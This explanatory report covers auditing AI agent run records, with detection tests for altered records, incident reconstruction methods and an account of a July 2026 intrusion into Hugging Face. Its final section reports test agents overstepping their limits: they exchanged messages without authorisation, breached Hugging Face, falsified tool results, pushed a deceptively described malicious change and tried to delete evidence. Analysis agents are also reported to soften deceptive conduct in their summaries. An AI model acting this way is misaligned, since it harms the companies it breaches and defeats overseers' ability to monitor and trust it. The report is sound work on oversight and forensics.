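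For the question about alterations, each model judged 115 altered copies and their 115 originals in separate sessions. The researchers had refined the alterations until a model comparing both copies side by side couldn't reliably pick the altered one, so cruder tampering might be easier to notice. (A second vendor's model still picked correctly in 61% of pairs, somewhat better than chance.)

Claude Sonnet 5 was the best reader according to the paper, although both it and Gemini flagged altered records at a rate 43.5 percentage points higher than clean ones. Which is better depends on how common alterations are. In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 records with ten altered, Claude Sonnet 5 would flag about five of the ten, along with 51 clean records. Gemini would flag about nine, along with 413 clean records. Roughly nine in ten flags would be false even with Claude Sonnet 5, the better reader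 in this case.

Claude Sonnet 5's answers also depended on how the question was worded. When asked only what had happened, it quoted the invented sentence from aider's false records as the agent's own report in all 14 cases. When asked whether each record was faithful, it objected to all 14 false records and to 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek objected to 11 of the 14 false records and to 11 of 14 honest ones. Neither model could tell records with a missing reply from honest records.

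### A second account of the same run

Every harness has to call a model and act on its surroundings by starting programs and changing files. Dai and colleagues placed a recorder outside the harness at both points. This *second writer* kept its own ledger of the run, sealed with a hash chain and anchored with a public timestamping service. A program then compared the ledger with the harness's own record. Anything found only in the ledger was an omission from the record, and anything found only in the record was an addition or a change.

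The comparison needs a rule for splitting each record format into units, and a short list of exemptions for text that a harness may legitimately write itself. In the most convincing test, the researchers fixed all the rules and exemptions before the 84 GPT-5.5 runs. The program reported 64 of 66 alterations, and its check for added or changed entries flagged none of the 84 clean records. The check for omissions reported gaps in 15 of those records, but every gap was a tool call that SWE-agent had actually dropped.

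The program might have raised no false alarms only because its rules were too loose to detect anything. To rule this out, the team compared each of 199 clean records, from this test and an earlier one, with the ledger of a run on a different task, and the program flagged all 199.

Results from the other tests were good but more mixed. The program flagged 109 of the 115 altered records in the earlier set, but with only the exemptions named in advance, it also flagged 37 of the 115 clean originals. That number fell to one only after the researchers read the records and added exemptions. On records from the remaining two harnesses, tested later under the rules fixed for the GPT-5.5 runs, the program caught 52 of 56 alterations with no false alarms. In another test, a model that knew the rules tried to insert one false entry in each of 100 records, and 35 got past the original check. The researchers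 repaired the check after the first 50 attempts, and the new version caught all of the next 50, but it also flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness.

The researchers registered 59 predictions for their later experiments. Forty-five held as written, one held in part, eleven failed, and two lapsed because they depended on one that had failed. Some of the failed predictions were about the checks themselves. The team predicted that the checks would flag at least 85% of added entries for a harness called Cline, but they flagged 8 of 10. For another harness, opencode, the team predicted at least 90% of changed entries, but the checks flagged 5 of 7. The ledger also needed more storage than predicted. As the team stored it, it took up 2.78 times the size of the records, although the data it strictly had to hold was only 1.08 times their size.

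The researchers originally planned to measure the ledger's value by how much it raised the corroborated share of readers' quotations. On the first 140 runs, it raised that share by 5 points for Claude Sonnet 5 and slightly lowered it for the other two models. The case for the second writer therefore rests on the counts of detected alterations, which weren't the original measure, though the researchers did register the most important of the detection tests in advance.

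### A second writer or a better reader

Dai and colleagues conclude that a record becomes evidence only when a second source also records the run, and that reading the record more skilfully is not enough. Part of this follows from logic. If two different runs could leave identical records, even the best reader cannot tell from the record which one took place. SWE-agent's records come close to this case because they look complete and orderly even though tool calls are missing.

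But false records often differ from honest ones. The invented sentence in aider's records reported a test run whose output appeared nowhere, and Claude Sonnet 5 noticed the problem when asked. More capable readers may well notice more. The experiment also gave the program two accounts to check for alterations, but gave the readers only one. Some readers did receive the ledger for the questions about what happened, but nobody asked them to use it to look for alterations. The study therefore gives strong evidence that a second account helps, but much weaker evidence about how a good reader with both accounts would compare with the program.

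A second writer doesn't replace the reader either. The program reports where two accounts differ, and both accounts of the €4,800 payment would correctly show the intake agent passing on €4,800. Somebody would still have to open the invoice and see that it was for €480. An insurer that mainly wants to find its own faults might reasonably start with better readers. If it expects claimants or regulators to dispute its records, a second writer looks like the better investment.

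The tests were also narrow, covering five harnesses, coding tasks of at most seven minutes, and one operator (the party that runs the system and its ledger). No study reported here has tried the method on claims handling, which takes longer and involves people.

### When one organisation runs both writers

The design assumes that the harness can't reach the ledger and that the operator is honest. For the 84 GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers enforced the first assumption by giving the harness and the ledger's recorder separate database accounts and allowing each run to connect to the outside only through the recorder. No other outside connection succeeded.

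Guarding against a dishonest operator is harder. If the insurer runs the harness and also controls the ledger, it can rewrite both so that they agree. The ledger still protects the insurer against a faulty harness, but gives a claimant little protection against the insurer. Giving the ledger to a different department would help somewhat, because a cover-up would need more people. Anchoring the ledger would prevent later rewriting, but not entries that were false when made.

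A copy that the operator doesn't hold is a better safeguard. The model's provider stored copies of all 708 model calls in those 84 runs, and every one matched the ledger exactly. In the later runs of Cline and opencode, however, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls. The provider's copies also cover only the messages to and from the model. And when a company runs its own model in its own harness, it is both provider and operator, so there is no outside copy.

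Ordinary business partners can fill part of the gap. The insurer's bank has its own record of the €4,800 transfer, and the claimant probably still has the invoice. The insurer can't alter either document, though neither was designed for auditing. For payments, at least, collecting such documents may be the cheapest way to get a second record of what happened.

Both accounts can miss some facts even when everyone is honest. The last result of a run never goes back to the model, so the ledger may hold only a code for whether the program that produced it succeeded. In 11 runs, a modified harness gave both the model and the record a passing result for a failed test. The model's messages contained the same false result as the record, but the code revealed the failure every time. However, the code can't show what a long result contained. The check for additions also skips the prompts that a harness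 writes, and neither account would include a manager's approval by telephone.

### What an agent writes about itself

Run records usually include the agent's own statements about what it did and why. Dai and colleagues label these statements *narration* and count them as uncorroborated, though auditors find them attractive because they read like witness statements. In one of their records, a tool's output confirmed that a test file was unchanged, and the agent's next message began "All checks pass". They counted only the tool's output as corroborated.

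According to the paper, a second writer can confirm that the model produced such a sentence, but not that its content is true. One reason the ledger did so little to raise readers' corroborated shares is that most of what they quoted from it was again the agent's own words.

The evidence an auditor needs next depends on whether the sentence reports an action or gives a reason. Suppose the insurer's assessment agent had written, "I compared the amount with the invoice and accepted the claim because they match." An auditor can look for the tool call that opened the invoice, but no log entry could confirm that the agent accepted the claim because the amounts matched. Even if the agent had opened the invoice and the amounts had matched, it might also have accepted the claim if they had differed.

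The insurer could test the reason only by experiment, for example by running the same model version on copies of the claim, some with matching amounts and some without. If the agent accepts both kinds equally often, the match wasn't causing it to accept them. One pair of runs would prove little, because the model's output is partly random. Even many runs would show only how the agent tends to behave on such claims, not what caused the decision on 17 June. *Hearsay* doesn't address what caused an action, because its labels identify only who wrote a passage.

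A record should therefore keep the agent's explanations but label them by author and by what could confirm them:

| Passage | Label | What could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| "I compared the amount with the invoice" | Action reported by the agent | A tool call that opened the invoice, in both accounts |
| "I accepted the claim because they match" | Reason stated by the agent, untested | Repeated runs with matching and differing amounts |
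| The bank's reply that it sent €4,800 | Tool output filed by the harness | The bank's own statement |

Software should assign the author labels, because the model readers were bad at identifying where their evidence came from. Each label should also point to the confirming entry, if there is one. Some agents write no explanations. In SWE-agent's 28 runs with GPT-5.5, the model sent only tool calls, so an audit could not have relied on stated reasons.

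If the harness's record contains no call that opened the invoice, the auditor can't yet conclude that the agent's sentence is false, because the harness may have dropped the call, as SWE-agent did with other calls. A complete ledger of the model's messages would settle the question. If the call is missing there too, the agent reported a comparison it never made.

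## How an incident is reconstructed from records

Once the insurer has records it can trust, it can start to work out how a €480 invoice led to a €4,800 payment. *Reconstruction* means establishing from surviving records what happened, in what order and under what conditions. People often confuse it with debugging, which aims to stop the fault. An engineer may do that by rewriting a prompt without learning what happened on 17 June. Reconstruction also differs from monitoring, which takes place while the agents run and someone can still block a payment. An explanation gives a reason for the outcome, such as "the intake agent overlooked a decimal point", and has to fit the facts established by the reconstruction.

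### Saving and collecting the records

The first step is to stop records from expiring, because investigations often start late. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Some evidence may be gone by the time someone reports an incident. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) notes that Anthropic at the time kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and, by agreement, stored nothing for some approved customers. If the insurer's provider also deleted records after 30 days, its copies from 17 June would disappear in mid-July.

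The insurer should therefore suspend deletion as soon as a complaint arrives, before anyone knows which records matter, and ask the provider and the bank to do the same. Even the EU's six-month minimum retention period may be too short for some attacks. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, a proposal for reporting attacks on agents, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) warn that the period could end before anyone recognises a compromise that an attacker built up gradually.

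Next, the investigator chooses the question and the time window. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, advise turning a broad question into one with specific signals to look for. Here, "Why did the system overpay?" becomes "At which step did €480 become €4,800, and why did no person see it before the transfer?", which points to particular entries. The time window is the morning of 17 June for the runs, and 2 March to 17 June for the approvals and changes.

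The investigator then collects every entry with the claim number, follows the parent links between runs, and adds the system changes from the longer window. Dropping incomplete runs, as an analyst might in routine work, can do harm here because a run that crashed halfway may be the most important one. Dubois and colleagues drop such runs in their worked example, which makes sense for comparing test scores, and they say that such choices depend on the goal.

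### Ordering events when clocks disagree

Each machine stamps its entries with its own clock. Suppose the intake agent recorded handing over the claim at 9:14:50, and the assessment agent recorded receiving it at 9:14:20. Sorting by timestamp would put the receipt before the handover.

The *happened-before relation*, which the computer scientist Leslie Lamport defined in 1978, orders events without a shared clock. Event $a$ happened before event $b$, written $a \rightarrow b$, if any of these holds:

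- $a$ and $b$ took place in the same process, and $a$ came first there;
- $a$ is the sending of a message and $b$ is its receipt;
- there is an event $c$ such that $a \rightarrow c$ and $c \rightarrow b$.

If neither $a \rightarrow b$ nor $b \rightarrow a$ holds, the events are *concurrent*, meaning these rules don't determine their order. A handover is a message, so it was sent before it was received, whatever the clocks showed. The investigator also learns that the assessment agent's clock was at least 30 seconds behind the intake agent's.

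Suppose the claimant uploaded a clearer copy of the invoice at 9:14:40, according to the web server's clock. No message connects the upload to the intake agent's reading of the invoice, and the investigator can't tell from the timestamps which came first when the clocks differ by half a minute. The investigator should record the order as unknown unless something else links the two events, such as a list showing that the new copy was among the files the agent received. Such gaps are more common when many agents work in parallel, as in the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face.

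### What the agent saw, and which rules applied

With the events in order, the investigator rebuilds the model's input at the step in question. The claim file alone isn't enough, because the harness controls what reaches the model. Suppose the invoice shows the amount as "480.0" with a faint decimal point. If a text-extraction tool had turned this into "4800" before it reached the model, the intake agent would have accurately copied the wrong number it received, and the fault would lie in the tool. Here, the stored request shows that the model received an image of the page with the point still visible.

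The simplest way to allow this check is to store the input. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes a research system, TRACE, that logs the complete context before each model call, along with the request sent to the provider. Another way is to recompute the input. The harness design in *L3M* (2026) records messages, tool results and rewinds in an append-only log and uses a fixed function to calculate the model's input from it, so logs with the same records always give the same input.

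This matters most in long runs, where harnesses save space by replacing older messages with a summary, a step known as *compaction*. Suppose the intake agent had noted "amount hard to read, check the original", and the summary left this out. The full transcript would contain the warning, but the model would not have had it when making its next decision. An investigator therefore needs both the original messages and the summary that replaced them. The investigator also needs to know what was in any memory that outlasts a run. Pustozerova and colleagues would record its version number, or its full contents if the agent can change them.

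The governance record contains the other conditions in force on 17 June, which were the model version, payment limit and risk class. All three had changed since the last approval, in March. Sidhu and colleagues also propose recording the oversight structure and escalation routes, so that an investigator can find out who should have reviewed the change to the payment limit.

### Stating rival explanations

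An investigator who starts with one explanation will probably find log entries that fit it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* offers a way to generate several explanations. It draws on "human factors" methods, which aviation investigators use to trace an accident back through a chain of causes, and sorts the causes of agent incidents into three classes.

| Class | What it covers | Possible explanation at the insurer | Evidence to check |
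|---|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, learning methods, system prompt, harness code | The new model version reads faint print less reliably | Model versions and change logs |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools, the information available | The invoice's format is easy to misread | The page image in the stored request |
| Cognitive errors | Failures of observation, understanding, decision-making or action | The assessment agent accepted the amount without checking it | Its tool calls |

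Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive error" for a flaw in observable behaviour and don't assume that agents think as people do. Such errors are closest to the harm, but they arise from the system and its context, so the three explanations in the table could all be true. A competing explanation would be that the claimant typed €4,800 on the claim form and the intake agent copied it, which a quick check of the form would confirm or rule out.

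Testing explanations requires records that somebody kept. Ezell and colleagues want developers and deployers to retain:

- complete inputs and outputs of the model and the harness's components, with times and identifiers;
- system documentation and a change log for each new version;
- the tool calls an agent attempted, what came back, how the agent got access, any errors, and the tool's state before, during and after.

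An incident report would contain less information, such as redacted logs, exact versions and basic facts about the tools. For severe incidents, developers should also be ready to give investigators secure access to the same model version and runtime environment.

Ezell and colleagues' one case study shows why public information isn't enough. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a malicious email make the assistant reveal private data. Public accounts showed that the software around the model had failed to filter the email, but not whether the model had mistaken the email's hidden instructions for a user's request or had identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. The case supports their list of records, but it doesn't test whether investigators who use the framework reach better conclusions.

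### Replaying a run

People use *replay* for two procedures. In a *playback*, software returns the recorded model replies and tool results, and no model runs. In a *rerun*, the model generates new replies. *NovaFabric*, the manual for an open-source recorder (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), calls running an agent again "a new experiment, not a reproduction".

*Repair or Resample?* (2026) sets out the conditions under which a playback can rebuild the recorded history exactly. The task, starting state, code and configuration must be the same, and the software's own steps must give the same result each time. The record must hold every model reply, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affected the run. The software must also check that each request matches the recorded one before it returns the stored answer.

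*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) combines the two procedures. It replays some steps from the record and runs the others live with new code, so engineers can test a repair against an old failure. For all six recorded failures tried, the tests failed on the faulty code and passed on the repaired code, though the model calls were simulated.

To find out why the intake agent misread the invoice, the insurer has to rerun it, but the results vary between runs. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Jaineet Shah (2026) explains that hosted models can give different answers even at temperature 0, the setting that is supposed to remove randomness, because rounding errors depend on how the provider batches requests. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) adds that fixing the random seed doesn't guarantee the same answer either. It also warns against feeding the agent a fixed list of tool replies, because the agent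 may make different requests the second time.

Restoring the environment can fail in less obvious ways. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools fail at random, then restored each state several times. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which calls failed. Once the researchers saved that too, all 24 matched. The test involved no AI model and the final score never changed, so it is weak evidence of how often this would mislead a real investigation. But because restored copies can agree with each other and still be wrong, an investigator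 should compare an unedited replay with the original run.

### Twenty reruns of one invoice

In an invented experiment, the insurer runs the intake agent 20 times on the original invoice and then 20 times on a reformatted copy that prints the amount as "€480.00", keeping the model version, prompt and tools the same. The agent reads the amount as €4,800 in 12 runs with the original and in 1 run with the reformatted copy.

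A single rerun with the original invoice would have had about a 40% chance of giving the right amount, and the investigator might then have ruled out the invoice as the cause. Forty runs are much more informative. The 95% confidence intervals for the error rate are roughly 39% to 78% with the original and 1% to 24% with the reformatted copy. If the format made no difference, a gap this large would occur in fewer than 1 in 2,000 such experiments.

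The result is good evidence that the original format makes a misreading much more likely with this model version and setup. If the true misreading rates are 60% for the original and 5% for the clean copy, at least eleven of every twelve misreadings of the original would not have happened with the clean copy. The format therefore probably caused the misreading on 17 June, but the agent also misread the clean copy once, so the misreading may have happened anyway.

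The reruns also don't show why the assessment agent failed to open the invoice, or whether other invoices cause the same failure. If the provider has withdrawn the model version that ran on 17 June, the counts come from a different version.

Reruns cost money, so it makes sense to use the existing records first. *agent-risk* (2026) reports sandbox tests of two proposed controls on agents' retries. The log alone wasn't enough to decide on either control, but rerunning only the cases it left unresolved was enough to decide on both, and took half the agent calls of a comparable live test.

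### Searching across many runs

The insurer also needs to know whether the misreading was isolated, when such errors began, and which change they followed. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that questions about hundreds of runs need structured fields recorded at the time, because extracting the facts later from free text is unreliable. For example, when Dubois and colleagues searched transcripts for refusals by keyword, they missed clear cases because models refused in so many different words.

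An amount field avoids that problem, but the run records don't contain the correct amount. Suppose, then, that a person rereads the invoices of 200 randomly chosen claims from each period between changes and compares them with the amounts that the intake agent passed on:

| Period | Change at its start | Tenfold misreadings in 200 claims |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March to 13 April | System approved | 0 |
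| 14 April to 8 May | Limit raised to €1,000 | 1 |
| 9 May to 1 June | New model version | 9 |
| 2 June to 17 June | Limit raised to €5,000 | 8 |

The error became common after the model changed. A search for large overpayments would probably have pointed to a different change, on 2 June. Before that date, a tenfold misreading usually pushed the amount over €1,000, so the claim went to a person who could correct it. The change an investigator identifies can therefore depend on whether they search for misreadings or overpayments.

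The timing doesn't prove that the new model version was responsible. If a large repair firm had switched to a fainter invoice layout in the same week, the table would look the same. The insurer could compare invoices with the same layout before and after 9 May, or rerun the same invoices with the earlier version if the provider still offers it.

Totals can also mislead when most cases are of one kind to begin with. Pakhomov and Nijkamp looked at a collection of simulated attacks on agents and found that 84.9% of the successful ones had arrived through replies from online services. But 84.6% of the test cases they could classify used that route, so the high share doesn't show that agents are worse at handling such replies. After adjustment, they found no clear difference between routes. Similarly, if most of the insurer's misread invoices came from garages, it would have to check what share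 of all its invoices came from garages before concluding that those were misread more often.

### Linking conclusions to evidence

An investigator may need to check a single sentence against thousands of entries. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) presents a review tool of the same name that lets a reader start from a conclusion and work backwards. The tool runs alongside a coding agent and copies the session's messages, tool calls and results into *trace records*. A language model then groups these into *evidence nodes*, such as a file or a command with its output, and groups those into *workflow nodes*, such as "inspect the data" or "validate the result". Labelled links between nodes record that an action *uses* or *produces* a file, that a change is *checked by* a test, or that a result *supports* a claim.

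Kim and colleagues demonstrate LEDGER on two sessions of OpenAI's coding agent Codex with GPT-5.5. In one, the agent analysed air-quality data, and a reviewer could trace the reported daily pattern back to the tables and plot behind it, and then to a script that had failed once before the agent repaired it. In the other, the agent added a function to a software library. The graph showed that the agent had handled missing nodes only after its first tests passed. It also showed which later test covered the repair.

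These are examples, not a controlled evaluation. Kim and colleagues don't compare LEDGER with an ordinary log viewer or measure whether reviewers find more errors with it. They acknowledge that the model may group records wrongly or choose the wrong link, so they keep the source records visible and call the graph an aid to review.

### Reporting what happened

Companies sometimes have to report an incident before they finish investigating it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models must report a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. They must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a summary by the law firm act legal,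 lists the required contents, including the chain of events, a description of the available evidence, and a root cause analysis covering the model's outputs and what contributed to them.

This resembles what Ezell and colleagues recommend, but the EU didn't take it from them. They quote the chain of events and the root cause analysis from an earlier draft of the code, and say the EU had not explained how to carry out such an analysis. The European Commission published a separate draft template for high-risk systems in September 2025. Sidhu and colleagues describe the Commission's approach as iterative, with a first report that covers what went wrong and the likely cause, and a final report that gives the definitive cause.

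The framework's influence is easier to see in research, where Pustozerova and colleagues cite it for the need to record which tools an agent actually used. For attacks, they would also record memory reads and writes, delegation, trust boundaries between components, and communication among agents. Their list is also a proposal, and no regulator has adopted it.

A €4,320 overpayment is probably too small to count as a serious incident under EU law, but the insurer's own report should still separate what it knows from what it suspects:

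| Finding | Confidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The system paid €4,800 on an invoice for €480 | Established | The bank's statement and the claimant's invoice |
| The error arose at the intake step | Established | The stored page image and the model's reply |
| The format made a misreading much more likely | High | 12 of 20 reruns against 1 of 20 |
| The new model version made misreadings more common | Moderate | Timing, with no test of the earlier version |
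| The assessment agent would have caught the error if it had opened the invoice | Unknown | No test |

### Order is not cause

The finding about the new model version gets only a moderate rating because, as Ojewale and colleagues concede, an audit trail shows the order of events but not their causes. The trail can't show what would have happened without the change of 9 May. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that nobody can tell from a finished transcript whether something caused a failure or merely accompanied it. They would require a rerun in which only the suspected cause differs, or a method validated against such reruns.

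Language models do badly when they try to find the cause of an incident by reading the records. Shah cites a best result of about 14% for identifying the responsible step on Who&When, a standard test. He proposes rerunning the agent many times from each step and measuring how often the outcome changes, but he has validated this method only on artificial cases with known answers. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) cautions that even a rerun from a saved state with one factor changed doesn't prove cause by itself. The investigator still has to repeat the run and consider what else might have differed.

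For some steps, an investigator doesn't need a rerun to work out what would otherwise have happened. If fixed code enforces the payment limit, the claim would certainly have gone to a person under the old limit of €1,000. It is less certain what that person would have done, since a busy clerk might not have opened the invoice either before approving €4,800.

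## The reconstruction of the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages without authorisation. About 700 took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and reached parts of its internal systems between 11 and 13 July. Three groups have reconstructed these events, each from different records.

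### What each group had to work with

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gave the first public account on 16 July. The company had a log of more than 17,000 events and could describe what the intruder did, but it didn't know which model was behind the attack or who was running it. OpenAI supplied the missing information on 21 July, when it announced that the agents were its own (SANS Internet Storm Center, *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*).

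OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. OpenAI could draw on its own security alerts, server logs and run records, and on the staff who had handled the alerts. CrowdStrike, a security company, helped validate the key findings.

The third account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), appeared on the same day. It reports findings from three visits to OpenAI's offices, totaling six days. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication.

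| Reconstruction | Main evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Agents' logs from an outside server, matched with its own platform logs | Who ran the agents, until 20 July |
| OpenAI | Internal alerts, server logs, run records and staff | No outside check on its account of its own decisions |
| METR and Redwood | Message board entries, about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning, and talks with nine researchers | No direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure or to the main model involved |

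Hugging Face inferred from the agent's actions that it wanted to steal the solutions to its test. Wijk and colleagues, who could also read the agents' reasoning, concluded that most of the agents wanted to find out how the automated scorer worked. Their conclusion has better support, because searching for solutions and searching for details of the scorer could involve much the same commands. But it relies on the agents' own statements of their reasons, and an AI model selected most of the passages that the investigators read.

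The accounts are also partly based on one another. Hugging Face relied on an OpenAI blog post for what had happened inside OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues took some technical details from the two companies' timelines, and OpenAI used the investigators' findings in its report. Agreement between the accounts is therefore most informative where each side had its own record. For example, Hugging Face reported cutting off the intruder's access on 13 July, and the transcripts held by OpenAI show agents losing access at that time.

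### The count of 17,600 actions

Hugging Face followed its first statement with a technical timeline in late July. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, reproduces the summary, which counts about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 clusters between 9 and 13 July. The daily figures in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* are consistent with that total:

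| Date | Actions |
|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 |
| 10 July | 1,135 |
| 11 July | 7,677 |
| 12 July | 3,892 |
| 13 July | 1,130 |
| Total | 17,613 |

The total includes actions outside Hugging Face's systems. The agents had used someone else's server as a base, and Hugging Face retrieved some of their logs from it while stopping the intrusion. It rebuilt the sequence of actions from those logs and then matched them with its own. If it had not been lucky enough to retrieve them, it might have seen only the activity that touched its own platform. The total covers only the actions that Hugging Face could recover, so the true number may be higher.

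Of the actions, 4,914 (28%) date from 9 and 10 July. OpenAI says agents first extracted internal data from a Hugging Face server early on 11 July. Much of the earlier activity was therefore preparation.

The summary also refers throughout to "the agent", in the singular. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on the report, likewise told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do. But Wijk and colleagues counted about 700 agents in the same attack. A list of commands from a shared server may not show how many agents issued them. To count the agents, an investigator needs the run identifiers that only the operator holds.

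### Rebuilding the messages and the clock

OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues data from the storage area that had served as the main message board, which held about 20 million files and folders. Of these, 1.2 million had a prefix that the agents used for their messages. Most were fragments, because the agents had split about 6,000 files into hundreds or thousands of pieces each. Grouping the fragments left just over 70,000 separate messages and files, so counting raw entries would have overstated the traffic about seventeenfold. With an OpenAI researcher, the investigators also examined the other 18.8 million entries and found nothing that looked like deliberate communication.

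OpenAI made this copy on 20 July. By then, agents had gained administrator access to the system that held the board, so they could have deleted or changed messages. The investigators found attempted deletions but no successful ones, and they think it unlikely that the agents altered the board in any important way. They can't rule this out because they had no transcripts from the later period.

The second body of evidence was about 1,300 transcripts, each recording the actions and raw reasoning from one agent's run. Most were very long, often many millions of *tokens*, the word fragments that models process. Each transcript had an approximate start and end time, but the individual actions had no timestamps, and OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct them all within the time and computing power available.

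So the investigators rebuilt the times. Agents sometimes learned the real time during a run, for instance by asking the computer for the date, and each such moment gave a fixed point. The investigators spread the messages between two fixed points evenly:

$$\hat t_k = t_a + \frac{k-a}{b-a}\,(t_b - t_a)$$

Here $\hat t_k$ is the estimated time of message $k$, and $t_a$ and $t_b$ are the known times of messages $a$ and $b$ on either side of it. If message 40 came at 10:00 and message 60 at 10:20, the formula puts message 50 at 10:10, because it assumes that every step takes equally long. If the first step after message 40 was a program that ran for 18 minutes, message 50 came at about 10:19.

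To test the method, the investigators hid known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. Over about 139,000 trials, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates fell within five minutes, and the worst was off by about nine hours. This test somewhat overstates the method's accuracy because known times tend to cluster, so a hidden one usually has another close by. A second check used 20 exact times that OpenAI looked up. Ten were for fixed points, which were correct to within a few seconds, and ten were for actions in between, where the estimates were correct to within a few minutes. That sample is small, and the investigators warn that some times near the start or end of a transcript may be off by hours.

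According to OpenAI's table of events, the agents discovered exposed Hugging Face credentials at 09:41 on 10 July and first succeeded in extracting internal data at 04:38 the next morning. Wijk and colleagues give times of about 09:40 and 04:40. The match is encouraging, though it may not be fully independent, because Wijk and colleagues took some details from the companies. OpenAI reports that fourteen working credentials were found on 10 July, but Wijk and colleagues report only two.

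The two accounts differ more over when the message board began on 8 July. OpenAI's table gives 16:01, whereas Wijk and colleagues give about 23:00. In the latter account, the agent that founded the board seems to have spent about seven hours making test entries before it posted a message for others to read. Both times could therefore be right, depending on whether the board began with the first entry or the first message.

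### How much the transcripts covered

An investigator who receives records from a company needs to know what is missing from them. Wijk and colleagues had an unusually good way to check, because the message board and the transcripts both recorded the same activity. They drew 100 random messages from the board, excluding files, and had AI agents search the transcripts for whoever wrote each one.

The search found the exact action behind 93 messages. For six more it found the agent but not the action, usually because the transcript broke off too early or had lost a stretch of activity when the agent's computing environment reset. One message had no identifiable author. (The detailed breakdown in the appendix adds up to 101, so it probably contains a small counting error.)

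From this, the investigators concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for "well over 95%" of the board's activity and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it. With only 100 messages, the 95% confidence interval runs from just under 95% to nearly 100% for the agents' share, and from about 86% to 97% for the share captured in the transcripts. The transcript figure fits the sample well, but "well over 95%" is slightly stronger than the sample alone can support. A separate estimate that 3% to 4% of the activity was lost to resets is consistent with both figures.

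The same check had given a much worse result earlier. On their first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They sampled 100 messages from the board, of which 15 concerned the Hugging Face attack, and could find the author of only three of those. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then repeated the check with about 300 messages that clearly concerned the attack and traced 25% of them. Allowing for some it had missed, OpenAI estimated the coverage at roughly 30%.

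The investigators had warned in their second draft that they might be missing important events. OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. These were selected because they mentioned the main board and dated from the relevant week.

The larger set changed what they thought had happened. A name that kept appearing on the board, which they had taken for a phase of some project, belonged to an agent that coordinated much of the work, and they could now follow its assignments to other agents. They also found that agents had falsified tool results in at least 96 transcripts, roughly 7% of the total, apparently as small tests, though subtler cases may have gone unnoticed.

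Even the larger set was sampled only from the main board, so it doesn't cover what agents sent each other elsewhere. OpenAI estimates that this board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages that passed through the same software service. The investigators thought this plausible but didn't check it carefully. They also found agents sharing files on outside services, although their searches suggested that this was a small part of the total.

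Some events remain unexplained despite the volume of evidence. At around 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the ones that had organised the attack. The investigators suspect that an outside process ended the runs, but they don't know what it was. A single entry in a governance record showing who or what stopped the runs, and why, would have been more useful than many more transcripts.

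### AI models as investigators

Three people couldn't read 1,300 transcripts of that length in six days, so they handed most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. These agents often managed teams of other agents. They produced well over a thousand pages of reports and used about $400,000 of computing credit. The investigators read many board messages and selected passages of transcripts themselves, but they admit that they often had to defer to the analysis agents.

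One agent left out a large amount of data when preparing a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators expect that other errors remain in the report.

Less obviously, the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository under a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent's write-up didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent then suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change. Neither analysis agent seems to have lied, but someone who read only their summaries would have viewed what happened too favorably.

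Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge a kind of conflict of interest. About 5% of the agents involved in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also analysed the evidence. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied to them, but they aren't confident they would have noticed.

They believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. Nobody had that much time, so the realistic alternative was to examine far less of the evidence. It is sensible to trust some of the findings more than others. The coverage estimate comes from a defined search with a countable result, and OpenAI had repeated an earlier version of it on a larger sample. Impressions of how deceptive or well organised the agents were depend much more on what the model highlighted.

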